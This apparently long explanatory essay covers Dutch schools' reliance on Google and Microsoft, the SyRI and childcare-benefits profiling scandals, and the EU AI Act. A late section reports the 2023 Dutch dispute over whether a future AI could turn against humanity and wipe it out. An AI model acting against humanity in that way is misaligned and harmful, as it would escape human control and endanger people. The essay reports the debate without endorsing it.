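The best argument for Martijn's remedy is that the market is unlikely to solve the problem. No European company sells a full replacement for either package, and low prices discourage anyone from building one. The competition authority can do little unless a company breaks the rules, and it is more likely to act against high prices than low ones. Large companies also sometimes buy up or overtake a promising alternative, boards complained, but nobody could buy up a public one.

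Dutch education already has many Dutch apps. Of 3,975 primary schools in a long-running study, 86 percent had at some point used ParnasSys, a Dutch system for tracking pupils' progress that runs on a Dutch company's servers. Schools lack a substitute for the combination of documents, mail, storage, video calls and logins that Google and Microsoft provide, which is much harder to build than an app. School boards would like a public system for pupil records, but this would mostly replace products such as ParnasSys and Magister, not those of Google and Microsoft.

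Experience abroad is only modestly encouraging. An earlier Dialogic study looked at five European alternatives, including Logineo, a school platform that a German state government had built. They were useful for particular tasks, but none could replace a whole package. De Moor and colleagues take inspiration from Framasoft, a French non-profit whose free software has 1.4 million users. But Framasoft offers a collection of separate tools, and its example shows little about what it would cost to support every Dutch school. The researchers call a public system expensive but don't estimate the price. They add that politicians find it easier to pay for a new project than for decades of maintenance, without which the software would soon be worse than what it replaced.

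Building an alternative isn't enough, because schools would also have to use it, and they may not if the familiar product is cheap and already works. Kennisnet, the public organisation that supports schools' IT, already runs a login service called Entree Federatie, but logging in with a Google or Microsoft account is the standard.

Among the other options, joint purchasing has the best record, since it produced both the privacy agreement and the low prices, but it has not produced more choice. Buyers could change this by demanding an exit plan, or by buying office software and teaching software separately, though that would mean more work and higher costs. De Moor and colleagues suggest a fund to help schools pay for switching.

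Open standards would reduce lock-in more directly, because a school could replace one product without replacing everything connected to it. Edu-V, a Dutch programme, is writing such standards for schools. Google and Microsoft give feedback but don't sit in the working groups, so the standards are less likely to bind them. If they joined, they would have far more staff than their competitors to shape the rules in their favour.

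European suppliers can already replace some parts of what Google and Microsoft provide. Nextcloud, a German company, offers file storage, and a German state has moved 30,000 civil servants' computers from Microsoft to open-source software. A board with one school can't plan and support such a move the way a state government can. De Moor and colleagues put the share of Nextcloud and the free office package LibreOffice in Dutch schools at zero.

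In its letter of July 2026, the Ministerie van OCW prefers joint agreements, open standards and European alternatives, and would develop public software "if needed". It sees a need in a few places, and gives priority to logins, then to the storage of important records, then to AI. This is a narrower version of Martijn's remedy and probably a better one. A public login would let a school change its other software without locking its pupils out, though it would not replace Google Classroom.

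Universities and colleges are much further along than schools. They have agreed to all use eduID, a public digital identity, by 2031, and are putting an extra €5 million into EduGenAI, a shared service that gives students and teachers access to AI models. Primary and secondary schools have less money and expertise. Kennisnet is still exploring whether to offer them something similar, and the ministry promised a more detailed plan for autumn 2026. People in the sector told the ministry that education is not yet locked into anyone's AI, but they may not have long to act, because Google and Microsoft already include Gemini and Copilot in their packages for schools.

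## Algorithmic decisions, generative AI and regulation

Algorithmic decision-making means letting software make or shape decisions about people, such as whom a government investigates for fraud. People can't choose the software a government uses for this, whereas schools can at least choose Google or Microsoft, even if they have few alternatives. It is unclear whether Martijn has published anything on government algorithms, on generative AI (models that produce text, images or code, such as those behind ChatGPT) or on the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI. But his concerns that profiling happens out of sight and can be wrong also apply to profiling by governments, which was involved in two Dutch scandals.

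### SyRI

Dutch authorities used SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, "system risk indication") to look for benefit and tax fraud. Amnesty International described it in an interview with the writer and philosopher Maxim Februari, who had joined a lawsuit against it. SyRI could combine data on people's property, education, pensions, debts, and energy and water use, and even on whether they had applied for a walking frame or a dog licence. The authorities had worked this way for some time under the name Black Box, without a legal basis until a change to the law in 2014 provided one.

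The data went into the system under code names. Software then ran each person through a decision tree, a series of questions with fixed answers. In the interview's made-up example, the software flags a person on unemployment benefit who drives an expensive Audi, but not someone with a good job who drives one. Analysts at the labour inspectorate examined the flagged cases, restored the real names and entered people in a register that several agencies could consult. Nobody told the people in the register, and the first sign they noticed might be a visit from a tax inspector.

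In Capelle aan den IJssel, a town near Rotterdam, SyRI flagged 113 people, and investigators found no fraud by 62 of them. Amnesty International concludes in its article that the algorithm was wrong more than half the time. That error rate doesn't show that the software chose badly, because investigators might have been wrong far more often if they had picked people at random. Measuring how much the software helped would require a randomly chosen comparison group, like the control groups in Facebook's advertising experiments.

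According to The Correspondent's *Can you expect algorithms to be unbiased?*, the authorities also used SyRI only in disadvantaged neighbourhoods. A system that searches only poor neighbourhoods will mostly find poor fraudsters, even if its decision tree is fair.

In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had kept the risk model secret, so neither the residents nor the judges could check how it selected people. The court accepted that a government may use new technology against fraud, but found that this law did too little to protect people's privacy.

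The state's lawyer had argued that Februari and the novelist Tommy Wieringa could not complain as individuals, because the government was looking at groups. This argument is weak because the system produced a list of names. The ruling also fits Martijn and Tokmetzis's view of privacy as a human right, since the case did not depend on whether most residents of Capelle minded the system.

### The childcare benefits scandal

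The childcare benefits scandal did much more damage. The Dutch tax authority, which also pays out childcare benefit, used a model that gave each application a risk score, and employees checked the applications with the highest scores. Unlike SyRI's decision tree, this model adjusted its own scoring based on earlier results.

According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction*, the model illegally used dual nationality as a risk characteristic. The Dutch privacy regulator found instead that the model used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen, and that the tax authority had separately kept records of dual nationality that it should have deleted. Either way, foreign parents were more likely to come under suspicion because of their nationality.

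The model also singled out people with low incomes. *Kritische theorie en de toeslagenaffaire*, an article on automated discrimination, compares the process to a fish trap. The model predicted more mistakes among poorer applicants, so officials mostly checked and corrected those applications. The model then learned from the corrections and focused on low incomes even more.

This can happen even if poorer applicants make no more mistakes than richer ones. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants in each group, and 10 percent of each group make a mistake. If officials check 800 of the poorer applicants and 200 of the richer ones, they will find about 80 mistakes among the poorer applicants and 20 among the richer ones. A model trained on data that counts unchecked applications as correct will then rate poorer applicants as four times as likely to make a mistake. Officials can avoid this by also checking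 some applications at random and training the model on those.

Thousands of parents faced false accusations of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. But the model caused only part of the harm. The employees who checked applications could not see why the model had given an application a high score. Some parents came under suspicion through investigations of childcare agencies rather than through the model. The tax authority also read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who had failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs could have to repay a whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. It refused many of these parents a payment plan because it considered them deliberate fraudsters.

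Wrong guesses therefore explain only some of what happened. A perfectly accurate model would have spared the parents who had done nothing wrong, but it would also have found every parent who had made a small mistake, and the tax authority would still have ruined those parents.

### Years of voluntary rules

The scandals led to a lot of advice. In *Opgave AI* (2021), a report by the government's scientific advisory council, Prins, Sheikh and colleagues recommended public registers of the algorithms the government uses. They added that a register is of little use unless officials discuss the algorithms with the people affected and regularly evaluate the register. They also wanted AI rules to address large-scale data collection and monopolies, two of Martijn's main subjects.

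The Dutch Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), which checks government spending, had already looked in *Aandacht voor algoritmes* at how the government keeps prejudice out of its software. For *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), it tested nine government algorithms, and only three met its standards. The sample was small, but the algorithms were in use after the SyRI ruling, when officials had good reason to be careful.

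In December 2023, Amnesty International (2023) complained that every measure the government had taken since the childcare scandal was voluntary. The new Dutch supervisor of algorithms agreed that it lacked binding instruments to monitor all risky algorithms. Some critics no longer think better supervision is enough. In June 2026, *De overheid moet stoppen met profileringsalgoritmen* (Benaissa and Dallinga, 2026), written for the Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom, called on the government to stop using profiling algorithms.

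A ban would prevent another SyRI, but officials would still have to decide whom to check, and their own prejudices are harder to test for than a model's. Checking people at random would be fairer, though it would bother many more honest people for each fraudster it caught.

### What the AI Act covers

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, is binding. It sets duties according to how risky a use is:

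| Use of AI | What the Act does | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring people on their behaviour or character, if this leads to unjustified or unrelated harm | Bans it | February 2025 |
| General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT | Requires documentation and a summary of the training data, and risk assessments for the most powerful models | August 2025 |
| Decisions on public benefits, credit, job applications or exam results | Treats them as high-risk, with duties on data, records and human oversight | December 2027 |
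| Safety components of products such as lifts and toys | Treats them as high-risk, with similar duties | August 2028 |
| Most targeted advertising and personalised offers | Imposes no high-risk duties | – |

The duties for high-risk systems would have addressed several faults of the childcare benefits model. Developers have to examine their data for bias. The officials who supervise a system must understand its limits and be able to overrule it. A public authority must assess a system's effect on people's rights before using it. The authority must also register the system in an EU database, which would make the Dutch registers less dependent on goodwill. People can also ask for an explanation when a high-risk system plays a part in a decision that seriously affects them.

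It is less clear whether the AI Act covers SyRI, because the Act doesn't count software as AI if it only follows rules that people have written. In December 2018 the responsible junior minister, Tamara van Ark, told parliament that SyRI did not yet use self-learning algorithms. If people wrote its decision tree entirely by hand, SyRI, the best-known Dutch case of algorithmic injustice, would fall outside the Act. The Act's ban on social scoring would then not apply to it, although Februari compared SyRI to China's social credit system.

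The Act also leaves room for dispute about fraud detection that does use AI. Its high-risk list includes systems that assess whether someone is entitled to a benefit, or that help to reduce or reclaim it. An authority could argue that its model does neither, because it only suggests whose file an official should open. That would be a poor reading of the law after the childcare scandal, in which the harm often began with such a suggestion, but the wording could rule it out more clearly. Software that selects tax returns for inspection is generally not on the high-risk list.

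The Act does even less about the commercial profiling that Martijn reported on. A bank must meet the high-risk duties if it uses AI to judge whether a customer can repay a loan, but not if it works out from her payments that she has had a baby and offers her a savings account. The high-risk list includes targeted job advertisements but not ads for shoes. The Act also does not limit how much data companies collect, which is a matter for European privacy law, or make it easier for a school to leave Google or Microsoft.

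It does ban AI that uses manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour and is likely to cause them significant harm. This is the danger Zuboff describes. Ordinary advertising would rarely meet the ban's conditions, especially if it works as poorly as Frederik and Martijn argued.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as benefits and a year later for products. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The main argument for the delay was that the technical standards that tell developers how to comply were late.

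The delay means that people who apply for benefits must wait another 16 months for the Act's protection. For many existing systems the wait could be longer, since the original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make them comply. Existing law offers some protection in the meantime. The court struck down SyRI under the 1950 European Convention on Human Rights, and privacy law already prohibited much of what the tax authority did. But people had to discover the abuse and fight it in court, whereas the AI Act is meant to make authorities look for problems in advance.

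### Generative AI and the argument over extinction

OpenAI successfully lobbied to keep ChatGPT out of the Act's high-risk category, according to a Time investigation cited by van Heezik (2023). His article in the weekly De Groene Amsterdammer, *Losgeslagen superintelligentie*, discusses a dispute among Dutch critics of AI that year. Some worried mainly about discrimination, privacy and the power of Big Tech, and others about a future AI that could wipe out humanity.

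The dispute peaked in June 2023 over a petition whose title means "Politicians, take control of AI". Joep Meindertsma, an entrepreneur who had founded the campaign group Pause AI, helped start it. His first draft said more about extinction, but he thought fewer people would sign that version, so the final one focused on prejudice, disinformation and privacy. Bits of Freedom and Waag, an Amsterdam research institute for technology and society, still refused to sign.

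Roel Dobbe, a computer scientist at Delft University of Technology, told van Heezik that the subject provoked such resistance because talk of superintelligence distracts from existing problems and gives technology companies a convenient way to avoid regulation. Statements by the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, offer some support for this. Before hosting a summit on AI safety in November 2023, he quoted a public warning about extinction and said that his government would not rush to regulate.

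But Pause AI was demanding something far more drastic than most regulation, and its members demonstrated outside the offices of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A company that wants to avoid regulation gains little from protesters who want to stop its main product. Van Heezik also traces much of the money for research on extinction risk to technology billionaires, some of whom had invested in AI companies. That funding is a good reason to check the researchers' claims carefully, but it doesn't determine whether they are right.

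Other critics rejected the danger itself. In *Het is tijd om van onze techno-angst af te komen*, a 2023 interview by the Dutch broadcaster HUMAN, Waag's director Marleen Stikker called the idea that AI would soon take on a life of its own "nonsense". Prins and colleagues had earlier listed the fear that AI might turn against humanity among the extreme images surrounding new technologies. Meindertsma, however, thought in 2023 that an AI capable of ending humanity might exist within a year. AI models have become far more capable since then, so none of these judgements is a reliable guide to the risk in 2026.

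The two camps disagreed over the petition but also had some common ground. Dobbe had little sympathy for the way OpenAI's safety team thought about AI, but he recognised the team's wish to commercialise it less hastily. In an interview announced by IViR, the University of Amsterdam's institute for information law, the researcher Balázs Bodó also wanted a pause, because companies had trained AI on one-sided and limited data, which is a problem with existing models. The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring suitably representative data for high-risk systems, but for general-purpose models it mainly requires companies to publish a summary of their training data.

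Martijn's published work is about present harms and corporate power, so his subjects are closer to those of Dobbe and Bits of Freedom. This doesn't mean he dismisses extinction risk. His and Frederik's answer to Zuboff rested on experiments with ads, which are not evidence of what a future AI could do, although it resembles the complaint that people who fear AI believe the industry's own boasts. Someone can also write about privacy for years and still worry about superintelligence, and Meindertsma told van Heezik that people who fear extinction often care about the other dangers too.
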